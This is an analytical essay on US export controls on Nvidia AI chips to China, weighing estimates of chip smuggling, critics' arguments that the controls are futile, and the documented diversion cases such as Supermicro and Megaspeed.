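At the top of Epoch AI's range for the year, 1.29 million, the lead falls to between six and seven times. If Huawei made half as many chips, which McGuire thinks more likely, the two results are about 16 and 8 times. This calculation is crude, since it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and legal imports, and compares Nvidia's worldwide output with China's supply. Still, smuggling may have brought the lead close to, and perhaps below, the lowest figure McGuire was comfortable with.

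He added that his tolerance for risk was very low and the gap should be as large as possible, so a smaller lead would presumably make him want stricter controls. He did not offer that figure as a condition for giving up the controls.

Setting a proper threshold would also require estimating the harm the controls do. They lose American companies sales and give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. If this harm is large, the controls could stop being worthwhile well before smugglers replace all the compute withheld from China, though blocking even a fifth of it might be enough if the harm is small.

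### Whether any evidence could count against it

In October 2023, when smuggling appeared to be small, Fist and Grunewald made four recommendations for understanding and reducing it in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. They estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their later median estimate for that year was about 140,000, eleven times as many, and they made six recommendations in response. Grunewald writes in *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception* that the United States should strengthen its export regime, not weaken it. A sceptic could fairly ask what amount of smuggling would have led them to a different conclusion.

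The same evidence can support both the claim that smuggling is large and the claim that the controls still work. An FDD policy brief (2026) discusses reports that the Chinese military has kept buying Nvidia chips, including for units that develop nuclear weapons, even as it uses more Huawei processors. FDD takes this as a sign that China lacks good alternatives, which suggests that the controls restrict something valuable. But if the reports are right, the controls also failed to keep chips from one of their main targets.

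I think the objection is only partly right. Better enforcement can make sense whether smuggling is low or high. Fist and Grunewald's 2023 paper also rested on a testable prediction that larger smuggling operations would follow, and Epoch AI finds that they did.

The claim that enforcement would work is the easiest to test. If Congress required location checks and gave the bureau more officers, and smuggling continued at the same rate, Sanders would be wrong, and heavy leakage would no longer be a reason to spend more on enforcement. Grunewald, Fist and McGuire could make their view easier to test by saying in advance how far they expect smuggling to fall, and by when.

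## The position that leakage makes the controls futile

Grunewald, Fist and McGuire respond to heavy smuggling by asking for better enforcement. Others conclude that the United States should loosen or drop the controls, for three main reasons that are often conflated. The first is that chips reach China anyway, so the controls deny it nothing. The second is that the controls enrich smugglers and deprive the United States of the oversight that would come with legal sales. The third is that the controls push China to build its own chips, which would be a reason to drop them even without smuggling.

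The best-known critics mostly rely on China's own chips, and say much less about smuggling than one might expect.

### What Huang and Raimondo meant

"All in all, the export control was a failure," Jensen Huang said in Taipei on 21 May 2025, according to RTHK's *Nvidia boss brands US chip curbs on China as 'failure'* (2025). He was criticising the assumptions behind the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had just declined to enforce. He argued that Chinese chipmakers were talented and that the controls had given them "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to speed up (SpaceDaily, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025). Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. Huang had a large commercial interest in the controls. A month earlier, Nvidia had announced a $5.5 billion write-down after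 the new licence requirement (Dyos, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, 2025).

Huang was still making this argument in December 2026, when he told the House committees in a written statement that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei gain scale and spread Chinese technology, according to Curi. He also accepted that national security must determine which sales the government permits, so he is arguing for looser controls rather than no controls.

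Gina Raimondo ran the controls as commerce secretary under President Biden. In December 2024, shortly before leaving office, she told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand", but also that keeping sensitive technology out of Beijing's hands remained important (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a ‘Fool’s Errand’*). In the same interview, she called export controls "speed bumps" and said that the CHIPS and Science Act, a $53 billion programme to support chipmaking and research in the United States, "matters more than export controls". She also said that "the only way to beat China is to stay ahead of them" (Van Gerven, 2025, *US Commerce Secretary*).

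Rasser and Sanders expect the controls to work roughly as a speed bump does, by slowing traffic. Raimondo ranked subsidies above controls. A year earlier, she had asked for more money to enforce the controls and said "We cannot let China get these chips", in Martin's *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (2023). The quoted remarks are not about smuggling.

### Whether the ban denies China anything

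People who say that chips arrive anyway can cite some large numbers. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI chip production, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so if all the chips were H100s, there would be more than a million.

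But even if many chips get through, China could still be getting fewer than it would without a ban. Suppose again that the controls would withhold 30 units of compute if everyone obeyed them, and that smugglers bring in 10. A million smuggled chips could amount to those 10 units or to all 30, so we can't tell from the number alone how much compute the ban withholds. The ban would deny China nothing only if smugglers brought in everything that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought legally.

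Leakage could make the controls futile if smuggling expanded to meet demand. Brokers would need to supply any quantity at close to the legal price, in lots large enough for a training cluster, and the largest Chinese companies would have to be willing to buy from them. The evidence on price is mixed, since Grunewald and Fist found small mark-ups and Epoch AI estimates large ones. The evidence on quantity is mostly against this view. Chinese companies legally bought nearly 1.5 million H20s. Many wanted them for inference, but it would be odd to buy so many if they could get unlimited H100s on the grey market at a similar price per unit of performance.

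The reaction to the November 2026 rule on remote access also counts against this position. eNCA's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026) carries an AFP report that recent US restrictions have largely cut Chinese labs off from newer chips. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the mood there as "worried". If smugglers could supply all the chips the labs wanted, losing access to rented ones would be only an inconvenience.

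It is harder to dismiss the argument that the ban denies China nothing because Beijing would keep the chips out anyway. When the United States allowed H20 sales to China again, China restricted them, and legal H200s then arrived slowly. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in its third quarter of 2026 equal about 94,000 H200s at Epoch AI's central price. Smugglers brought in about 120,000 H100e in an average quarter of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate. The legal trade, which both governments restricted, may therefore have been smaller than the smuggling.

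The argument holds only if Beijing would also turn away the best American chips, and would keep doing so if Washington offered them without conditions. The H200 case doesn't show this, because Washington was rationing that chip too. Beijing might also be more willing to admit Blackwell chips, which are much better than anything China makes, than older chips that compete with Huawei's.

A weaker version of this argument is that the controls fail if even a few important users get what they need. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that Chinese developers were "still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models". This is evidence that the controls have gaps, but not that smuggling is the main one, because the developers could have bought some of those chips before the rules changed and rented others. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer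 of 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that controls on compute "cannot work without dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy into the ...". The history fits this fairly well, since the rules began with the A100 and now reach foreign data centres that rent chips out. Each extension adds costs for companies that have nothing to do with China. This is a good reason to count the cost of enforcement, but a rule that needs repeated fixes can still block many chips between fixes.

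Mueller also compares chips with cryptography, which the US government treated as a weapon and tried to control in the 1990s until businesses and civil society forced it to back down. The comparison is weak where leakage is concerned, because encryption is software, and once one copy leaks anyone can reproduce it for almost nothing. Smuggling one H100 into China adds only that chip, and the next one has to be smuggled too.

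### Smugglers' profits and lost oversight

The ban raises the price of chips inside China, and brokers keep much of the difference, which came to $53 million in one deal on Epoch AI's list. Legal sales would remove most of that margin and much of the reason to run shell companies and falsify shipping papers.

The more important part of the argument is oversight. A legal exporter knows who the buyer is and can attach conditions, while a smuggled server may go to anyone. Lifting the ban would bring smuggled chips under oversight but also let more chips in. In the invented example, it would make 10 smuggled units legal and add 20 more. If smugglers were already bringing in 25 of the 30 units, it would make those 25 legal and add only 5. At some level of leakage, lifting the ban becomes attractive, provided that the oversight is real.

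Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's trade blacklist. If this is right, a licence does little to guarantee that Washington knows who the buyer is. US officials also have little power to inspect or recover a chip once it is in China, even if it was exported legally.

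Patel and colleagues make a better case for oversight, but it applies to rented chips. They argue that when a Chinese lab uses Nvidia chips in a data centre outside China, the United States can monitor what the lab does and cut it off "almost instantly". American companies also keep the profits, and China has slightly less reason to adopt its own hardware. These are all advantages over smuggling, but the first two are also advantages over legal sales to China. Patel and colleagues favour some restrictions rather than concluding that controls are futile, and they think worldwide licensing of the kind the Biden administration proposed makes the most sense. They object to closing off remote access, which the November 2026 rule partly does.

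### Whether the ban builds up Chinese chipmakers

Mueller's main charge is that the United States is creating the rival it fears. Chinese companies were willing customers for American chips, and he argues that cutting them off only helps the Communist Party achieve the self-sufficiency it wants.

The usual evidence is Nvidia's falling market share in China. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm IDC that Nvidia had 34% of the country's data-centre accelerator market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%. Mills gives Nvidia 55% for 2025, against 41% for Chinese makers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that Chinese suppliers will eventually hold 90% of the market.

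Market share is a poor test on its own, because banning a company's products lowers its share whether or not anyone replaces them. Suppose Nvidia sells 95 chips in China and local firms sell 5. If a ban cuts Nvidia's sales to 20 and the local firms still sell 5, their share rises from 5% to 20% even though they sell no more chips than before. We need unit counts to show that China is building more chips.

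IDC also has these figures. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) gives Nvidia's shipments and their rate of decline, and AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives the rest. The 2025 numbers below are calculated from the growth rates.

| Accelerators shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
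| Nvidia | about 1,210,000 | 678,000 | −44% |
| Huawei | about 308,000 | 572,000 | +86% |
| All non-GPU accelerators, including Huawei's | about 564,000 | 1,016,000 | about +80% |

Nvidia makes graphics processing units (GPUs). Huawei and three other Chinese suppliers account for 95% of the non-GPU accelerators. The growth of the non-GPU suppliers is real, since they shipped about 450,000 more chips while Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer.

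China may even have gained training compute from this exchange. If the missing Nvidia chips were all H20s, they would have provided about 80,000 H100e. Huawei's additional 264,000 chips would have provided about 158,000 if they performed like the Ascend 910C, at DeepSeek's figure of 60% of an H100. Restricting the H20 therefore looks counterproductive, at least for training. This comparison leaves out the H100s and B200s that China would have bought if it could, which are most of what the controls are meant to withhold.

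The figures also appear to leave out smuggled chips, since AdValorem says they don't include the B200 or B300. If smugglers kept up Epoch AI's central rate for 2025 and brought in only H100s, they would add 240,000 Nvidia chips in six months. Nvidia's share would then be 41% instead of 34%.

It is harder to say how much of the growth the controls caused. China Money Network blames Nvidia's decline on both Washington's restrictions and Beijing's promotion of local chips. Mueller himself cites a $47 billion Chinese state fund for semiconductors, launched in 2024, as the latest step in a drive for self-sufficiency. The more determined Beijing already was, the less of the growth the American ban can explain. Huawei's figures may also partly reflect the dies that TSMC made for it through front companies. If so, part of the growth came from a different leak in the controls rather than from Chinese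 factories.

The timing gives Mueller some support. Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips by the time Huang persuaded Trump to allow H200 sales, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story. But if Beijing now prefers Huawei whatever Washington does, the damage is hard to undo, and substitution is a stronger argument against having imposed the controls in 2022 than for lifting them today.

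The Chinese replacements are also not yet as good. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Chinese suppliers have more than half the market but Nvidia still dominates the most demanding work. Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told AFP that Nvidia's chips make top-level work "faster and easier" but "are no longer the only path". Stephen Wu of the investment fund Carthage Capital added that Chinese companies make up the difference by using more chips, which cheap electricity and state subsidies make possible. The gap may narrow soon. eNCA reports that Huawei expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and that DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei hardware.

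The controls would fail to reduce China's compute only if they caused China to make enough extra chips to replace those that smugglers don't bring in, which is 20 units in the invented example. China could reach that level gradually, and a critic can reasonably argue that a few years of shortage aren't worth creating a permanent competitor. McGuire would answer that the separate controls on chipmaking equipment keep Chinese production well below demand.

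A Chinese company that can easily get smuggled H100s has less reason to put up with Huawei's chips and rewrite its software for them. So a critic can't claim both that smugglers meet all of China's demand and that the ban forces Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips.

### Denying diversion while calling the controls futile

It would be inconsistent to claim both that hardly any chips leak into China and that leakage makes the controls futile. Huang came closest to claiming both in May 2025, but his two statements are compatible because he blamed the controls' failure on Chinese competitors. Raimondo and Mueller don't deny smuggling, and Patel and colleagues think there is a great deal of it.

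Huang's position in 2025 had a different problem. If no chips were leaking, China did not get the chips that Nvidia could no longer sell there, so the controls were doing what they were directly meant to do. He could still argue that they would do too much harm in the long run. His admission in December 2026 that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips weakens the case that China went without the chips Nvidia could not sell there, because some of the sales that Nvidia appeared to have lost in China may have taken place in Singapore or Malaysia instead.

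## What the documented cases add up to

Every published estimate of the total starts from some part of the same evidence: interviews with sellers in China, a 2025 Financial Times investigation, and about a dozen alleged cases from court documents and the press. Epoch AI estimates that the alleged cases total about 282,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total, and in the larger one prosecutors have explicitly placed only about a fifth of the servers, by value, in China.

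### Sellers and orders in 2024

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were offering controlled Nvidia chips on online marketplaces in China, and said it had been in direct contact with 25 of them. A month later the New York Times counted nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI, which reviewed both investigations, notes that many of the Journal's sellers had dozens of chips a month. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

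Neither newspaper gave a total, and these details are consistent with a wide range of totals. Seventy sellers moving three dozen chips each a month would sell about 30,000 a year. If each filled one order of 250 chips a month, they would sell 210,000. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate their sales, and the two newspapers probably found many of the same sellers. But these estimates could still be too low, because a broker with a few large customers has no need to advertise.

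Epoch AI found five deals in the press that were specific enough to count one by one. A college student handled six chips and a Shenzhen merchant handled 60 A100s. Three brokers arranged much larger orders, of about 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips:

6 + 60 + 2,000 + 2,400 + 4,800 ≈ 9,300 chips

The Center for a New American Security estimated about 140,000 for 2024 alone, or fifteen times as many. So the market reporting is good evidence that a Chinese company with money could order controlled chips in 2024, in lots of up to a few thousand, but much weaker evidence of how many chips all the sellers moved in total.

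It also does not show where the sellers got their stock. Dozens of small sellers could each have had their own smugglers, or all have bought from two or three large operations. In the second case, a few successful prosecutions could remove most of the supply.

### A billion dollars in three months

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of controlled Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China in about three months. The US restricted the H20 during the same period, from April to July.

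According to Epoch AI, press evidence on resale comes from interviews, photographs of the chips in China and sale contracts that reporters saw. The contracts are better evidence than what sellers told reporters in 2024, because a contract normally records a price and a date. TVC News, summarising the Financial Times investigation, reports that wholesalers in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces sold B200s, H100s and H200s in those months. From May, several distributors were supplying B200s to data-centre companies that serve Chinese AI developers. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth* notes that the newspaper found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the sales or knew of them.

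One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for nearly $400 million of the total. No seller in the 2024 reports operated on a similar scale. The largest order they describe, for 4,800 chips, was worth $230 million at grey-market prices.

Epoch AI assumes that 55% of the chips were B200s, which the Financial Times described as the most widely available model. It puts the billion dollars at about 24,000 chips:

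24,000 × (0.55 × 2.5 + 0.45 × 1) ≈ 44,000 H100e

Multiplying this three-month figure by four would not give a reliable total for the year, because the H20 restriction pushed buyers towards the grey market. Epoch AI notes that demand there seemed to fall once Washington lifted the restriction. Nobody has established whether smuggling picked up again after Beijing itself limited H20 imports.

If an importer sells a server to a wholesaler, who then sells it to a data centre, a reporter who sees both contracts could count it twice. A server sold in May may also have already crossed the border in March. This delay matters little for the B200, which was too new for anyone to have held much old stock, but it could matter for the H100.

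### The Supermicro servers

The largest alleged case involves servers from Supermicro, a US manufacturer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company, identified only as "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that three men, including Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw, arranged the purchases for buyers in China. They have not charged Company-1, Supermicro or Nvidia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

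The $2.5 billion figure is the value of what Company-1 bought. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a specific value. That shipment included B200s and H200s, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

For the rest, the indictment alleges more generally that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers, and that brokers sent most of what it ordered to China. "Most" means more than half, so Epoch AI assumes in its model that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived. The table converts each value to chips using Epoch AI's ratio of dollars to chips for this case.

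| What reached China | Value | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shipments of April and May 2025 | $510 million | 16,000 | 29,000 |
| Half of what Company-1 bought | $1.25 billion | 40,000 | 71,000 |
| Everything Company-1 bought | $2.5 billion | 80,000 | 141,000 |

These conversions assume that half the chips were B200s. At Epoch AI's central prices, the $2.5 billion would buy about 98,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s or H200s, and about 167,000 if they were all B200s. The timing of the orders suggests a large share of B200s. Fortune (2026), citing the indictment, reports that Company-1 brought in $99.7 million in Supermicro's 2024 fiscal year, which ended that June. Nearly all of the $2.5 billion therefore came later, and much of it may have come after the B200 was available.

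Another problem is that the $2.5 billion is the price of whole servers, while 80,000 is roughly the number of chips it would buy alone. If the rest of the server adds 38% to the cost of the chips, as in the earlier breakdown, the number falls to about 58,000. The error is probably smaller than that, because Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, reportedly imported 136,000 chips in hardware worth $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per chip including the rest of the server. At that price, Company-1 would have bought about 74,000 chips.

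The number of servers provides another check on the conversion from dollars to chips. Supermicro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at an August 2025 audit of Company-1's purchases, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 16,900 chips, close to the 16,000 that $510 million would buy. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the conversion is about right.

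An FBI official gave a much lower number, "hundreds of servers", in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Even 999 servers would have to cost about $510,000 each to reach $510 million, which is high for a server with eight chips, so he was probably speaking loosely.

#### Where else the servers could have gone

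*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a test that doesn't depend on the indictment. Citing Bloomberg, it names the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and says that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

His figure is easy to reproduce. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, server included, the chips would need

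80,000 × 1.3 kW ≈ 104 MW,

and B200s draw more. If Thailand has 300 megawatts, one little-known company would have needed over a third of the country's capacity.

This is strong evidence that the servers weren't all running in Thailand, but weaker evidence that they went to China. OBON could have left some in a warehouse, where they would draw no power, or sent some to Malaysia, which has far more data centres. Those servers wouldn't be smuggled chips, even though they weren't where the paperwork put them. The check also doesn't show whether half the servers left or nearly all of them, since even half would have needed about 50 megawatts.

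### Epoch AI's table of alleged cases

Epoch AI lists twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chips allegedly left their declared buyer or route for China. The list covers the five press deals as well as the court cases. This is a shortened version:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | Share of all H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
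| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | 2% |
| A broker known as "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 | 2% |
| A broker known as "William" | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1% |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | 1% |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1% |
| Janford Realtor and two smaller cases | 466 | 147 | Under 0.1% |
| **Total, as Epoch AI gives it** | **157,000** | **282,000** | |

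(The rows are rounded, so they don't add up exactly to the totals.)

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e, or 89%, and the ten remaining cases for about 28,000. Supermicro and Megaspeed's share of the number of chips is a little lower, at 83%, because Epoch AI assumes that many of their chips were B200s and that those in the other ten cases were nearly all H100s or A100s.

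The total is therefore about as reliable as those two rows. It would fall by a tenth if all the smaller cases were false, and by nearly two-fifths if the Megaspeed chips never went to China. The Megaspeed row covers chips that an Nvidia audit did not find. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips.

The smaller rows also vary in quality. The Hao Global figure is among the best because a plea deal supports it. The Aperia and Li Ming figures are less precise than they look. They match the alleged values of $250 million and $140 million divided by $25,000 per chip, so both seem to be converted from dollars. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty in Singapore. The public figure for ALX was also a dollar value. Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025) appears to describe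 the same case, and it reports that the authorities cited tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

### Why the sum is neither a floor nor a ceiling

Epoch AI warns against treating the 282,000 H100e in the documented cases as a minimum, because some of those chips may never have reached China.

Most of the allegations are unproven, and a court could accept that a scheme existed without accepting the largest figure for it. A strict reading would count only the $510 million for Supermicro and nothing for Megaspeed, and leave the smaller cases as they are:

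29,000 + 0 + 28,000 = 57,000 H100e

That is a fifth of the headline figure, from the same list of cases. Epoch AI's own assumptions fall between the two. It counts from half to all of the Supermicro servers and from none to all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips. At the midpoint of both ranges, the cases total about 190,000 H100e.

#### Chips stopped on the way

Officials often announce the value of everything a network tried to move. In the December 2025 case (Hao Global in the table), the $160 million figure covers chips that the Houston network had trafficked "or attempted to traffic", according to Newsio's *U.S. uncovers scheme to reroute Nvidia GPUs worth $160 million to China* (2025). Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s that probably reached China according to the plea deal. At Epoch's central price, these would cost about $45 million, less than a third of the announced figure.

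A total of smuggled chips should exclude failed attempts. Fortune (2026) reports that the government is seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s. They appear to be from the Janford case, where investigators stopped a second shipment after 400 A100s had already gone. In the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors allege that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips for China, which is a plan to buy, not a delivery. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed, but someone adding up press releases could easily include them.

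#### The same servers counted twice

Prosecutors mostly find diversion and journalists in China mostly find resale, so the same server can appear in both an indictment and a newspaper investigation.

This could have happened on a large scale in the spring of 2025. The $510 million worth of Supermicro servers allegedly went to China in April and May, at the start of the Financial Times's three months. Epoch AI points out that the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro as a popular brand on the black market. Prosecutors value the servers at the manufacturer's price, though, and the newspaper's figure is a resale value. At a mark-up of one and a half to two times,

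$510 million × 1.5 = $765 million

$510 million × 2 = $1.02 billion

so the Supermicro shipments could by themselves explain most or all of the Financial Times's billion. They probably don't, because the newspaper also found Dell and Asus servers, and other smugglers may have handled some of the Supermicro ones. But it would be wrong to add the newspaper's 44,000 H100e to the 282,000.

Adding a smaller case, Sharetronic, to the total could count the same chips a third time. Sharetronic, a Chinese data-centre supplier, sold 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million in May and June 2025, as Tom's Hardware reports from a Bloomberg investigation. With eight chips each, the servers would hold about 2,500. Bloomberg could not tell where the servers came from. They may have been part of the Supermicro shipments, and the sale may have been part of the Financial Times's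 total.

Epoch AI avoids most of this by making separate estimates of all smuggling from the diversions and the resales, then blending them. It also judges that Megaspeed and Company-1 are different companies with different suppliers, so its two biggest rows shouldn't overlap. The smaller rows might overlap, since the brokers "Mike" and "William" may have got their H100s from another company on the list.

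#### Cases nobody has found

Unproven charges, failed shipments and double counting make the sum too high, while undiscovered smuggling, which researchers have to estimate, makes it too low. If the known cases really amount to 190,000 H100e and more than a third of smuggled compute is still undiscovered, the true total is above 282,000.

The true total is likely higher than 300,000, but Epoch AI's claim that this is "almost certain" seems too strong given its own numbers. Its estimate from the diversion cases alone has a 90% interval that starts at 180,000, and even its combined interval starts slightly below 300,000.

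### Cases disclosed since April 2026

The biggest new US prosecution since Epoch AI published its table in April 2026 came on 1 October, in the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). A grand jury indicted Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of controlled servers to China. The charges are unproven. At Epoch AI's central prices, $300 million would buy about 12,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s or H200s, and about 20,000 if they were all B200s. Both figures would be somewhat lower after paying for the rest of the server. The case would rank third in the table, far behind Megaspeed.

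In August, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung indicted nine people over an order for 130 servers with B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. At eight chips per server, that is 592 chips, or about 1,500 H100e if a B300 counts the same as a B200. Counting the whole order would overstate the alleged smuggling by about three-quarters.

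These two cases add 13,000 to 22,000 H100e, or 5 to 8%, to Epoch AI's estimate of 282,000. They matter more as a sign that the April list was incomplete. If Lui's alleged shipments took place before the end of 2025, a case larger than ten of Epoch AI's twelve was missing from the public record when Epoch AI made its estimate. But prosecutors have not yet announced another case on the scale of Supermicro, and they would probably have announced a few by now if schemes that size were common.

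The evidence for the Supermicro case became stronger in October, when one of the three defendants, the broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls (he is described as a contractor in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). His plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it does less to settle whether $510 million or $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

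That uncertainty affects any attempt to add up the US cases. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, combines Supermicro, Lui, Hao Global and Janford:

$510 million + $300 million + $160 million + $4 million = $974 million

If the full $2.5 billion for Supermicro is counted, the same four cases total almost $3 billion. This figure also includes all of the Houston network's $160 million in chips, much of which the network only attempted to smuggle.

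#### What trade records pick up

C4ADS (2026), a US research group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade and procurement records for smuggled chips. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

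C4ADS says these small figures almost certainly understate the volume of smuggling. It counted only chips that the records mention explicitly, and in the large US cases prosecutors allege false paperwork, so a search like this would miss most of those shipments. The findings do confirm, without relying on sellers or prosecutors, that some restricted chips reached China.

#### A report of 240,000 chips

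The largest new figure comes from news reports rather than a court case. In November 2026, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* linked a former Megaspeed executive to shipments of at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips. The companies involved reportedly moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*.

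If that is right, this one network moved at least roughly 240,000 H100e, nearly as much as all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined. It is too early to add the figure to their total, because Grunewald traces it to two people who know the executive and says it is unclear how much of it overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling chips.

It is also unclear how many of the chips are in China. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026), which relays a South Korean broadcaster's account of the story, says the network supplied "chips or access to their computing power". It adds that the broadcaster's account did not establish how much arrived physically. If half of the 240,000 chips stayed in Malaysian data centres and Chinese companies rented them, only about 120,000 were smuggled, and some of those could already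 be counted in the Megaspeed row.

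## Megaspeed and the chips an audit did not find

Megaspeed buys Nvidia chips, installs them in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and rents them out to customers that include Alibaba. Customs records, an audit by Nvidia and an investigation by two US government departments all concern where the chips are, but the number that reached mainland China could still be zero, or it could be more than 50,000.

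### How a little-known company came to buy so much

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), 7Road sold the subsidiary five months after the first US chip controls to a firm controlled by Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. In November 2023 her firm sold it to a shell company owned by a Singaporean, and four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, and by November 2025 it had imported hardware worth about 800 times that amount.

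Megaspeed's tiny office and lack of a visible source of money make it look like the front companies that smugglers use, but its money may have come from Alibaba. Grunewald cites reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* reports, citing three people with direct knowledge, that Nvidia's sales team introduced the two in 2022, months before the controls took effect. If Alibaba wanted to use chips abroad without owning them, it had good reason to finance a company that would buy them and rent them out.

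### Where the figure of 50,000 comes from

Bloomberg worked out Megaspeed's imports from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. According to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of its December 2025 investigation, more than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells. Nvidia's audit, which it carried out in late 2025 at the US government's request, accounted for about 86,000 chips:

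136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

Accounts differ on what Nvidia was counting. Grunewald writes that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips, meaning that inspectors looked for them and failed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, and that this count was 50,000 short. Nvidia's sales list may therefore have been incomplete, in which case nobody may have looked for the other 50,000.

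The published numbers fit Stanciuc's version slightly better. Inventory details that Nvidia shared with US officials showed only a few thousand Blackwells in Megaspeed's data centres. If more than 68,000 of the imported chips were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were older models. Even if inspectors saw every older chip and, say, 4,000 Blackwells, they would have seen fewer than 72,000 chips, not 86,000. So the 86,000 probably includes chips that nobody saw in a data centre, unless one of the reported figures is wrong.

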